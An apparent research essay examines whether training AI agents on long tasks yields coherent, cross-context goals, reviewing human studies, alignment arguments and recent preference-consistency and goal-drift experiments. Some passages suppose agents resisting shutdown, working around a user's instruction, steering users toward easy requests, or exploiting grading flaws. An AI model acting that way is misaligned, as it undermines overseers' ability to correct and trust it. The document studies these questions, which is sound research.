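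Choices about time show a similar inconsistency. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making*, people chose a smaller, sooner gain over a larger, later one 74% of the time, but bid more for the sooner gain only 31% of the time. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) reports that people's choices between the same risky options also depend on whether the options are described as gains or losses, even when both descriptions are complete.

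### From people to trained agents

The experiments on persistence and on reversals used different people, but both patterns are so common that many people must show both. If 70% of a group persist with a worse goal and 60% reverse their preferences between two bets, at least 30% do both. The exact overlap depends on the tasks, and none of these studies measured it. Still, it would be very surprising if the people who finish long projects were the ones whose preferences never reverse.

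People are therefore good evidence for P2. A capable agent can pursue a goal steadily while its preferences depend on how someone elicits them. People are also evidence against inferring a coherent utility function from a record of finished projects, since that inference would often be wrong about them.

But the laboratory games lasted minutes. People who finish long projects often have deadlines, contracts and colleagues to keep them on course, and some of their steadiness may come from these. Similarly, a coding agent may be steady partly because the program around it stores its plan and limits when it can switch.

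The human case is much weaker evidence of what training would produce. Evolution, upbringing and a lifetime of varied experience shaped human persistence, whereas policy-gradient training adjusts a network according to its scores on particular tasks. Cheng and colleagues designed the restaurant game so that staying committed after the push takes more steps than switching restaurants. An agent trained over many rounds to take the fewest steps would probably learn to switch. People's behavior in the game shows that they bring a habit of commitment to it, but not that the game would reward that habit.

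Some of the proposed benefits may not apply to language models either. A model that can compare plans using little compute has less reason to avoid reconsidering them, and a model working alone has less need to look predictable to others. A model might instead pick up both commitment and inconsistent preferences by imitating human writing before reinforcement learning begins. If so, its similarity to people would come from the starting policy, with little contribution from pressure against thrashing.

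People also revise their aims when they notice a conflict. In one game in the 2025 study, a computer-controlled character moved around the same map. Players knew that both characters could go to the same restaurant without affecting each other's results. They normally kept to their first choice about 96.5% of the time, but only 77.4% of the time when both characters headed for the same restaurant at once. Cheng and colleagues interpret the drop as people giving way to avoid a clash.

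That was a conflict with somebody else's apparent goal, not between two of the player's own preferences. It shows that commitment can yield to considerations outside the task, but it doesn't show that people who discover a cycle in their preferences remove it. If they usually did, inconsistent preferences might survive mainly where nobody had noticed them, and an agent that examined its choices more closely than people do might keep fewer.

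## The argument that stability within a task grows into unified goals

The experiments on human persistence used short games with simple rules and few surprises. A defender of coherent utility can reply that over a project of several months, almost any plan made at the start will break down, and that an agent that keeps recovering must be aiming at something beyond the plan. If so, a committed agent with inconsistent preferences would fall behind as tasks got longer, and P3 would fail.

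Nate Soares argues along these lines in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Some people had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and asked when those who had predicted goal-directed AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two facts were more or less the same. He thought it would be nearly contradictory for models to master long tasks without showing more signs of wanting things.

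Soares means wanting "in the behaviorist sense," without any claim about feelings or inner workings. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say it did if it removed oranges somebody had put in it, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in. Soares treats this kind of wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program has some of it, because it steers the board toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

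One commenter objected that a chess program will do nothing if its opponent tips over the board. This is a good reason to specify which obstacles an agent can overcome. A chess program pursues checkmate only against legal moves. Soares argues that the obstacles in long real-world tasks are too varied for an agent to overcome with such a narrow kind of pursuit.

### Why a plan made in advance is not enough

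Soares has explained elsewhere why an agent can't avoid this by planning for everything at the start. If a project will bring ten surprises that could each take five forms, a complete plan needs 5^10 branches, or almost 10 million. Even in chess, nobody could write down a full list of replies before the game. Some surprises also change how the agent understands the problem, as when an experiment gives a result that none of the agent's theories allowed for. The agent then has to rethink the problem, and it can't do that in advance for every possible result.

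This rules out the simplest kind of plan commitment, in which the agent never reconsiders. It also shows that better rules, such as reconsidering a plan once it has proven to fail, are incomplete. That rule determines when the agent should drop its plan, but the agent can't choose a new one without knowing what the old one was for.

A number game that John Wentworth describes in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) makes the gap easy to see. A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player picks one of four moves:

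- Double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone.
- Add 2.
- Subtract 1.
- Halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

A move that would take the number outside the range does nothing. Only the final number earns points.

Suppose the player wants the highest final number and holds 23 with two turns left. The best plan is to add 2, which gives 25, and then use the fourth move, which triples an odd number and adds 1, to reach 76. Suppose also that, unlike in Wentworth's game, something knocks the number down from 25 to 24 after the first of these moves. An agent that sticks to its plan still uses the fourth move, but 24 is even, so the move halves it and the agent ends with 12. An agent that knows it wants a high number adds 2 and ends with 26. A switching margin would not help an agent that had only the list of moves, because it couldn't tell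 that 26 is better than 12.

Obstacles in real projects often force an agent to settle for less than it was asked for. Suppose a user wants a module made faster by Friday, with the same interface and no new libraries. These four requirements allow 16 combinations of met and unmet, and if the agent can't meet all four, it has to decide which to give up. With ten requirements there are 1,024 combinations, and no user will rank them all in advance, so the agent needs some general way to compare partial successes. If its priorities keep changing, it may thrash between them, as the agent with the cache did between designs.

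Recovering from obstacles doesn't require consistent preferences over everything, though. The agent with cyclic preferences among three designs recovered when plan A failed, because it ranked any finished design above none. It needed a stable distinction between success and failure, which it could have even though its preferences among the finished designs were cyclic. The more often obstacles prevent full success, the more of the possible outcomes the agent needs to rank. But it needs that ranking for the current project, and the obstacles don't require it to use the same ranking in the next one.

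### From ordinary obstacles to shutdown

Soares also concludes that if an agent is very good at getting past obstacles and turns out to be pursuing the wrong target, it would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

Another commenter suggested a way to make the requirement on such an agent exact. If a system reaches its target with probability p, the obstacles that defeat it can have a total probability of at most 1 − p. This is demanding when obstacles are common. An agent that meets 50 obstacles in a project and overcomes each with probability 0.99 finishes only about 60% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it can fail at only about one obstacle in 475.

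An agent can have a high success rate on long tasks without overcoming rare obstacles. If somebody tried to shut it down in one training episode out of 10,000, always complying would lower its success rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. A good record on long tasks is therefore almost no evidence about how the agent responds to shutdown. Soares's conclusion depends on whether an agent trained to get around missing libraries and failed tests would also try to get around people.

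It might not, because an agent can have other aims that weigh against finishing. In a later review of the essay, Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, notes that an AI could want both to complete a long project and to act with integrity, as many people do. If its desire to act with integrity is stronger, it will do so when the two conflict. Byrnes adds that developers might build an AI whose pursuit of a goal doesn't extend to situations like shutdown, or could choose not to build AIs that pursue long projects on their own. He thinks all three are possible in principle but difficult in practice.

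### Stored values have to agree with one another

An agent that is often surprised can't work out every consequence of every move each time. It needs estimates of how good intermediate situations are, such as having a working test or an extra day before the deadline. Wentworth's game shows why these estimates have to be consistent with one another.

With ten turns and four moves per turn, there are 4^10 sequences of moves, or just over a million. A player can avoid checking them all by working backward from the last turn and storing the best final score reachable from each number at each turn. That takes only 100 × 10 = 1,000 entries.

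Take the player who holds 23 with two turns left and scores whatever number is left at the end.

| First move | Number after it | Best final number with one turn left |
|---|---|---|
| Double if divisible by 5 | 23 | 70 |
| Add 2 | 25 | 76 |
| Subtract 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Halve if even, otherwise triple and add 1 | 70 | 72 |

The stored value of 23 with two turns left should be the highest figure in the last column, 76. The same relation holds at every earlier turn. If V(n, t) is the stored value of the number n at turn t, then

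V(23, t) = max[ V(23, t+1), V(25, t+1), V(22, t+1), V(70, t+1) ]

Wentworth calls the stored values coherent if each one satisfies its version of this equation at every turn. If the values are coherent and match the points available at the end, a player can play perfectly while looking only one move ahead.

Now suppose one entry is wrong, and the player has stored 90 instead of 72 for holding 70 with one turn left. The player moves from 23 to 70, expecting 90, and ends with 72, 4 fewer than the 76 available. Someone could have found the mistake without watching the game, because no single move from 70 leads to anything above 72.

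Separate decisions in a long task work together only if they use compatible values. Suppose that in one part of a three-month project, an agent pays $100 to save an hour of computing, and in another it uses an extra hour of computing to save $40. The hours cancel out, and the project has lost $60. Using any single price for an hour throughout the project would have prevented this, because no price makes both decisions worthwhile.

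Plan commitment does not prevent this kind of loss. The agent did not switch plans, repeat a step or undo its own work, so a rule against thrashing does not apply. If a long task contains hundreds of such decisions and the grader scores the final result closely, an agent with consistent values will do better than one that only sticks to its plans. This is a serious problem for P3 on long tasks with many trade-offs, and a stronger argument for coherence than the one from thrashing.

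The argument still covers only one project at a time. Wentworth stresses that the equation for 23 is the same whatever the final numbers are worth. If the lowest final number won instead, the player should subtract 1, which gives 22, and then halve it, which gives 11. The stored values would be different, but they would satisfy the same equation. An agent that plays for high numbers on Monday and low numbers on Tuesday can have coherent values on both days, even though it ranks 76 above 11 on Monday and below it on Tuesday. Similarly, an agent could price an hour of computing at $30 throughout one project and $110 throughout the next without losing money within either.

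Stored values would carry over to other tasks if the agent stored them in a task-independent form. This is plausible for some values, because a network's weights stay the same from one episode to the next. An agent may well learn that passing tests is good in general. But the same weights can also store values that vary with the instructions, and an agent that played both versions of the game well would need values of this kind.

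No stored values can fit a preference cycle if each choice must have a strictly higher value than the option it replaces. Wentworth points out that values can fit a cycle only if every option in it has the same value and the system may break ties in any way. The grader gave the coding agent's three designs equal values, so cycling among them was compatible with maximizing the score, provided that the agent still had enough steps left to finish.

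These results cover only a simple setting. Wentworth assumes that utility comes only at the end, that nothing happens by chance, and that the stored values are exact, though he expects the argument to extend to approximate cases. If an agent can also gain or lose utility at each step, any set of stored values fits some utility function. Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act honorably at every step. This person has goals but is not simply maximizing a distant outcome.

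Another commenter pointed out that if a language model's situation is the whole text so far, the model never returns to the same situation and can reach each one by only one path. Every possible policy then counts as coherent, so Wentworth's argument, like U6, is informative only if we describe outcomes more coarsely.

### One general goal or many habits

Neither obstacles nor stored values require an agent to have the same goal in different episodes. The remaining argument for unified goals is that one general goal may be a simpler way to succeed at many tasks than a separate habit for each.

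Suppose a network can learn a separate habit for each kind of task, and each habit takes up 200 units of its capacity. A general planner takes 50,000 units, plus 20 for each kind of task to work out how its goal applies there. For N kinds of task, the habits need 200N units and the planner needs 50,000 + 20N, so the planner uses less capacity once there are more than about 278 kinds. With 1,000 kinds, the habits need 200,000 units and the planner 70,000. These figures are invented, but any large piece of shared machinery saves capacity if enough tasks use it. If training tends to find solutions that use less capacity, then training on more varied tasks should favor planners with general goals. Such a planner would also have a goal to pursue in a new kind of task, where an agent with only habits might have no habit that applied.

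There is little direct evidence for this argument. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops a related idea for answering questions. A model with correct answers to only a few questions could fit them in many ways, most of which would do badly on the rest. The paper proposes using coherence across questions to choose among these fits, much as statisticians penalize complicated hypotheses to avoid fitting noise. That makes it more plausible that coherence and simplicity go together. But the paper is about a model's answers rather than its goals, and its method optimizes for coherence, whereas outcome reward on separate tasks does not.

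The argument also compares an agent that has a general goal with one that has many separate habits, when it should compare it with an agent that has a general planner and takes its goal from the user's instructions. Training tasks have different targets, such as fixing a particular bug or finding a particular fact, so even an agent that always wants a high score has to read the instructions to work out what will score well. Both agents therefore need the planner and the ability to interpret instructions. Simplicity is a good reason to expect one planner instead of many habits, but a much weaker reason to expect the planner to have a fixed goal.

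A defender might answer that doing what the user asks is itself a single goal that holds in every episode. That is true in a loose sense, but users leave many details open. An agent that cares only about following instructions may have no stable ranking of the designs, date formats or wordings that would satisfy a given instruction, so its choices among them could still form a cycle.

An agent that adopts each instruction when it arrives also differs from one that wants, as an outcome, for instructions to be satisfied. Only the second has a reason to influence which instructions it gets, for example by steering users toward easy requests. Both could do equally well on training tasks where the instructions are already fixed.

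Training starts from a language model that has already learned many habits from text, and keeping those habits may take less change than replacing them with one goal. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting policy, which suggests that the amount of change required could matter more than which solution would be simplest overall.

Soares expects AIs to end up with a "tangled web of correlates" of what their developers intended, rather than a single goal. His second claim, for which he admits giving even less argument, is that the targets an AI learns to pursue need not be the ones it was trained on. His example is human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. The invention of birth control made it clear that people had not been aiming at descendants as such.

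If he is right, an agent could be very persistent and still lack coherent utility, since its many wants may conflict or change in strength with the situation. Humans and their ancestors also evolved under selection in a huge variety of situations, and humans still have many separate wants. Reinforcement learning works quite differently from evolution, so this is only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that selection across varied situations reliably produces a unified goal.

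### Does a goal taken from the prompt count as wanting?

In the comments on Soares's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Soares had overstated the connection between long tasks and wanting. Suppose a system is good at finding the action that would produce the most of X. To test whether it wants X, Christiano suggested asking it how to produce the most of Y. If it answers just as well, it may simply be good at predicting what actions lead to, without wanting X. The player who switches between high and low numbers can easily work out how to get either.

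Christiano accused Soares of moving between two meanings of "want." In the first, a language model with tools already wants things, because it will work around obstacles to do what somebody asked, but people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous mostly require the second, in which a model has wants that people can't control or detect by testing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defended Soares. He agreed that language models showed little sign of preferences that lasted over time unless a prompt or a surrounding program gave them some. But he held that such a model does want things once it is set up this way, and that wanting comes in degrees. He noted that Soares had claimed that success at long tasks goes with wanting, and had not said that the wanting must be hidden or uncontrollable. Kokotajlo treated whether people can see and control what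 an AI wants as a separate question, and he agreed that an AI that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe.

The two disagree more about what to call models' behavior than about the behavior itself. If Kokotajlo's usage is right, Soares's claim is probably true, because an agent that finishes long and unpredictable tasks has to steer toward an outcome. But then the claim supports only consistency within an episode, and U6 requires more than that. An agent can want a faster module all week because a user asked for one, then want a smaller module the next week because another user asked for that.

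Another participant, Ryan Greenblatt, found the agents of 2023 fairly reassuring because people had written the programs that kept the models on course and could read the models' intermediate goals in their written reasoning. He added that this reassurance would no longer hold if most of an agent's persistence came from reinforcement learning. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train agents for long tasks, so the reassurance is weaker. But training can also make an agent more persistent in pursuing goals that people supply, as it did with the Crafter agent that learned to follow human-written plans.

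The length of time over which an agent is scored also matters. One commenter imagined training an AI for six-month projects by having a person rate how much each hour of its work seemed to help. The AI might learn to want good ratings, while only the reviewer cared about the result six months away. Companies work partly like this, since an employee who wants to please a manager can contribute to a ten-year strategy without caring about it. Someone replied that companies still depend on what the people in them want. The commenter agreed, but doubted that those wants had to be long-term. Hourly reviews may steer the project less well than scoring the final result would, in which case developers will be tempted to score the result instead.

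One critic gave a 70% chance that by December 1, 2025, AIs could write novels that blinded judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If so, he was 85% confident that AIs could do it while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4, with no general goals that carried over between situations. Another commenter answered that the disagreement was about what "tool-like" means, and that nobody yet knew how to measure it. The critic suggested asking a sample of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. The deadline has passed, but even if AIs can write such novels, testing the second claim requires evidence of what a model aims at when it isn't writing a novel.

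### How a goal might outlast its episode

A goal taken from the prompt and a goal carried across episodes can produce the same behavior as long as the user asks for what the agent already wants. The behavior differs when the user asks for something else. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to leave a slow module alone because another team depends on its exact timing. An agent that made code faster only because earlier prompts asked for it will comply, while an agent that carries that goal across episodes has a reason to look for a way around the instruction, or at least to keep bringing the subject up.

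Christiano rejects Soares's argument but gives what may be the best reason to expect goals of the second kind. He thinks a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of contexts is particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that accompanied reward throughout training. He expects this tendency to grow as models become more capable in general, with no special role for long tasks. The variety of contexts matters because a goal that helps in all of them could carry over from one to another. But an agent that simply adopts each user's goal could also get high reward in all of them, and reward does not favor either kind of agent when both earn the same amount.

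Vague instructions could also lead an agent from stability within a task to unified goals. If a user tells an agent to run a small business well for a year, the agent has to decide how much an hour of staff time is worth, how much risk to accept, and when to put a loyal customer ahead of a profitable one. Its decisions have to be consistent with one another, or the business will lose money as the project did when it bought computing time at $100 an hour and sold it at $40. The instruction does not supply these values, so the agent has to find them elsewhere. Since the same network runs every business it is given, it may use the same defaults each time.

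This seems to me the most plausible way for long tasks to lead to cross-context consistency.

The argument requires only that the network's defaults change little with the setting, not that training reward agreement between episodes. But those defaults might change a great deal. The agent could infer from one business's records that an hour of staff time is worth $30 and from another's that it is worth $110, or the wording of the instruction could shift the figure for no good reason. As long as the agent used one figure throughout each year, neither business would lose money through inconsistency, and training would have nothing to correct.

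An agent may also carry something other than a fixed list of valued outcomes from one episode to the next. One commenter on Soares's essay compared many human wants to a pie-making business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without ever trying to keep itself going. Another replied that the owner still has lasting wants, such as money and status, which the business serves. The first commenter agreed that something lasting lies behind such wants, but compared it to a Go player's sense of an elegant move, which feels valuable in itself but changes with experience. An AI built like this would work very persistently to make a module faster while that was its job, then drop the goal when the job ended. It would keep a sense of what is worth doing, which later projects could revise.

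## How consistent capable models' preferences are across contexts

If pressure against thrashing makes preferences coherent (U4 and U5), models that can handle longer tasks should also rank outcomes more consistently across wordings, tasks and episodes. If the pressure only strengthens plan commitment, models could become much steadier within an episode while their rankings still change between contexts.

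Even if both kinds of consistency rise together, training on long tasks may not be the cause. Newer models are also usually larger, have learned from more text and reason for longer before they answer, and any of these differences could make preferences more consistent. Most studies compare different models, so they cannot separate these causes. They also measure different things: what a model picks when asked, what it does when its choice has an effect, and how much its results vary when it repeats a task.

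### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They had each model choose between two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

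They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the language model prefers x to y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which maps 0 to 50%, 1 to about 84% and 2 to about 98%. If x and y have average utilities of 1.6 and 1.0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time. On this measure, the model's preferences are coherent to the extent that the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting.

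Utility functions fit the preferences of larger models better. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1%, whereas coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

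In tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Mazeika and colleagues also found that each model's rankings remained strongly correlated across seven languages and across changes in spelling, phrasing and option labels. They asked the preference questions after long records of software repair, the test closest to an agent's work, and the fitted utilities barely changed as the records grew. But the models' answers had no effect on the software, and particular outcomes could still switch order despite a strong overall correlation.

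These results are good evidence that larger models give more orderly answers, but weak evidence that training against thrashing causes this. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and most of the models they tested date from before developers trained heavily on long agentic tasks. They also found that larger models' utilities are more alike, and they suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If coherence also comes from that text, it would be present before reinforcement learning began.

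One of their results suggests that one kind of inconsistency grows with scale. When models chose between $1,000 now and various sums later, hyperbolic discounting described the larger models' choices better than the smaller models'. Hyperbolic discounting is what made the person in the earlier example plan to wait for $100 and then take the $50. A model that applied the same discount curve starting from each new day would abandon its plans in the same way, even if its answers on any one day contained no cycles.

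### What happens when the question changes

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was listed first. It always took the money when offered $10,000 and always took the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking the first option as a sign of indifference in a forced choice. They found that counting such answers as a 50–50 split made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

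GPT-4o might be indifferent between $3,000 and the car, or its preferences might be incomplete, like those of the person with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If it is indifferent, an extra $100 should make it take the money. If it kept picking the first option over a wide range of sums, that would suggest incomplete preferences.

Forcing a choice can hide a model's lack of preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depends, and they gave such answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time when stating their preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) replied to Mazeika and colleagues by asking models about countries with and without a neutral option. Without that option, the models ranked some countries above others, much as in the original study, but the results were very different with it. Some neutral answers may come from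 training that teaches models not to take sides, so they don't prove that a model has no ranking. But a model's decisiveness in a forced choice is not good evidence that its preferences are complete.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote three worse and three better versions of each, and compared each original and its six variants with the same 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. If it prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

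For each set of seven versions and each comparison outcome, Ajayi and colleagues checked whether the model chose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these checks passed. The models could distinguish better versions from worse ones, since they picked the better one 97.3% of the time when they compared two directly.

The test is strict because a single dip makes a sequence fail. Each sequence has six steps from one version to the next, so if errors were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would require mistakes at only about 8% of the steps. These comparisons are also harder than those in Mazeika and colleagues' random triples, which often contain outcomes far apart in value. The two studies are therefore compatible, since large models can rank very different outcomes consistently and still make more mistakes among similar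 ones.

The test can also be too easy, because a model passes if it rejects all seven versions in favor of the comparison outcome. Such a model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest (80.1%) although its choices changed little as the versions improved.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 54.1% and the much older and smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 to 58.6% and GPT-5.4-Mini to 74.3%, but lowered GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on outcomes about life and species but 39% on personal freedom.

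*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that a hotel-booking agent's choices shifted strongly with how its prompt was set up, including what the prompt told it about the user. Such shifts are not always a fault, since a good travel agent should pay more for a view when the customer wants one. They are inconsistent only if the agent chooses differently for the same customer, rooms and prices because of an irrelevant change in wording.

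### Choices that have consequences

In the studies so far, the model's answer had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. Some tasks were questions to answer, and others were professional assignments from the GDPval collection, in fields such as finance and engineering.

More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices among questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. Some weaker models strongly favored whichever option came first or second, and this alone can create cycles. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for professional tasks. With 13 models, the −0.25 could easily be chance. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, because choices that depend on position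 are incoherent whatever the cause. That is a fair description of behavior, but if the trend comes mostly from more capable models being less likely to choose by position, it is weak evidence that their goals are more unified.

The models also showed preferences that their developers probably did not intend. More capable models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. Nearly all the models preferred questions that invited the kind of abstract reflection they produce when free to write anything. This is some evidence that models have default preferences that the user did not supply, which a long, vaguely specified project might bring out. The experiment did not test whether a model would act on these preferences while doing a different job.

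Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes influences its other work. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices among policies and among lives saved in different groups, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

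Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Adding a direct appeal for effort produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. Work for causes that most models would consider harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

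A model with coherent utility might also produce this result if it valued doing its job well, just as a conscientious translator does equally good work for every acceptable client. But the fitted utilities did not describe what the models were trying to achieve while they wrote, so a consistent ranking in a questionnaire is not enough to show that an agent pursues that ranking in its work.

Studies of other decisions also found that models' choices differ from their stated preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers about trade-offs with their choices in multi-round games. In the games, models favored their own payoff more than their answers had suggested. The gap remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning cannot be the whole explanation. *Can Revealed Preferences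 Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

### How much results vary between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked whether models fail in the same way each time, as they might if they were pursuing a wrong goal, or in a different way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) repeats each task at least 30 times and divides a model's error into two parts:

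error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a coding agent scores 1 when a test passes and 0 when it fails. If the test passes in 80% of runs, the average score is 0.8, so bias² is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the total error is 0.2, so error-incoherence, the share of total error due to variance, is 80%. If the test passes in only 20% of runs, bias² is 0.64, the variance is still 0.16, and error-incoherence is 20%. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a better agent looks more incoherent.

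Error-incoherence is more informative when there are several tests. An agent that always passes one test and always fails another has the same average score as an agent that passes each test half the time. The first agent's error-incoherence is 0, because it always fails the same test, and the second agent's is 50%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning on multiple-choice questions and with the number of actions in software repair. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this pattern, so the researchers also split each task's runs into a shorter and a longer half. The longer runs scored about as well but had higher error-incoherence. This does not show that length causes inconsistency, because an unusual mistake may itself make a run longer.

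The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on task difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

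In the "Hot Mess" paper, Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent, even though it would hardly ever make a mistake. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments on reasoning length do not settle the conclusion. A commenter on the first critique, apparently one of the "Hot Mess" authors, agreed that some of the paper's writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, defended the approach, saying he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to how superintelligent systems will fail.

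The larger problem for the dispute about coherent utility is that variation between runs does not measure whether preferences are consistent. The committed agent that always rewrites design A as B, B as C and C as A has cyclic preferences, yet it delivers the same result every time it starts from A. An agent that valued the designs equally and picked one at random would vary from run to run and still have a coherent utility function. The results do suggest that work does not automatically become more predictable as it gets longer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly found that agents' consistency between runs and under rewording improved less than their accuracy.

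### Goal drift in long episodes

Studies of goal drift measure within-episode consistency more directly, by giving an agent a goal and checking whether it keeps to it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated investment fund. They prompted each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. The agent then received simulated news reports and emails from colleagues that pressured it toward the other goal but contained no order to switch.

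The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximize profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimize emissions. A more forceful prompt greatly reduced the drift. With that prompt, the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

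The difference between the two goals might reflect a preference for cutting emissions that the models already had. The messages in favor of cutting emissions might also have been more persuasive, or a bare instruction to make profits might have seemed to leave room for other concerns.

Newer models are much steadier. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a forceful prompt and found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except the old GPT-4o-mini. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, although both had resisted the same pressure when they started fresh. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Results for most of the others varied a lot between runs.

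Menon and colleagues also changed the goal partway through a run. After an agent had maximized profits for 15 steps, they edited its original prompt to tell it to minimize emissions, without sending a new message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning continued to maximize profits, perhaps because they had not detected the edit. Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first.

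In both experiments, the goal that an agent pursued steadily came from its prompt or its history. Qwen3-235B behaved as if committed to whatever it had been doing earlier in the run, and the GPT models behaved as if committed to the current instruction. An agent with a strong goal of its own about profits or emissions should have resisted at least one of the assigned goals. However, these models have no reason to care much about a simulated fund, and they are about a year behind current models. The results show that models can become much steadier within an episode without any sign of a goal that lasts from one episode to the next.

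*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) predicts that long tasks will push models toward coherence, because such tasks reward stable responses to setbacks. But it also notes that models' personas still drift over long conversations and agentic sessions, so this pressure has not yet produced a stable character even within a session.

### Before and after training on long tasks

The most direct test would be to measure how consistently a model ranks outcomes across contexts, train it on long tasks, and measure again. No published study appears to have done this. A few come close, but each either trains on something other than long tasks or measures something other than cross-context consistency.

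In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave the small model gpt-oss-20b a preference by training it to follow a short list of rules, including one to favor America. When asked to choose between an American company and a foreign one, the model went from rarely picking the American one to almost always picking it. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking other rules on the list. In one version, the model worked through coding tasks over many turns and could earn reward by exploiting flaws in the grading.

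This later training often weakened the preference for America, even though the reward had nothing to do with companies or countries. It did not replace the preference with a more coherent one. The result may not generalize well to ordinary training on long tasks, because the preference was new and the reward taught the model to violate the rules it had learned along with that preference.

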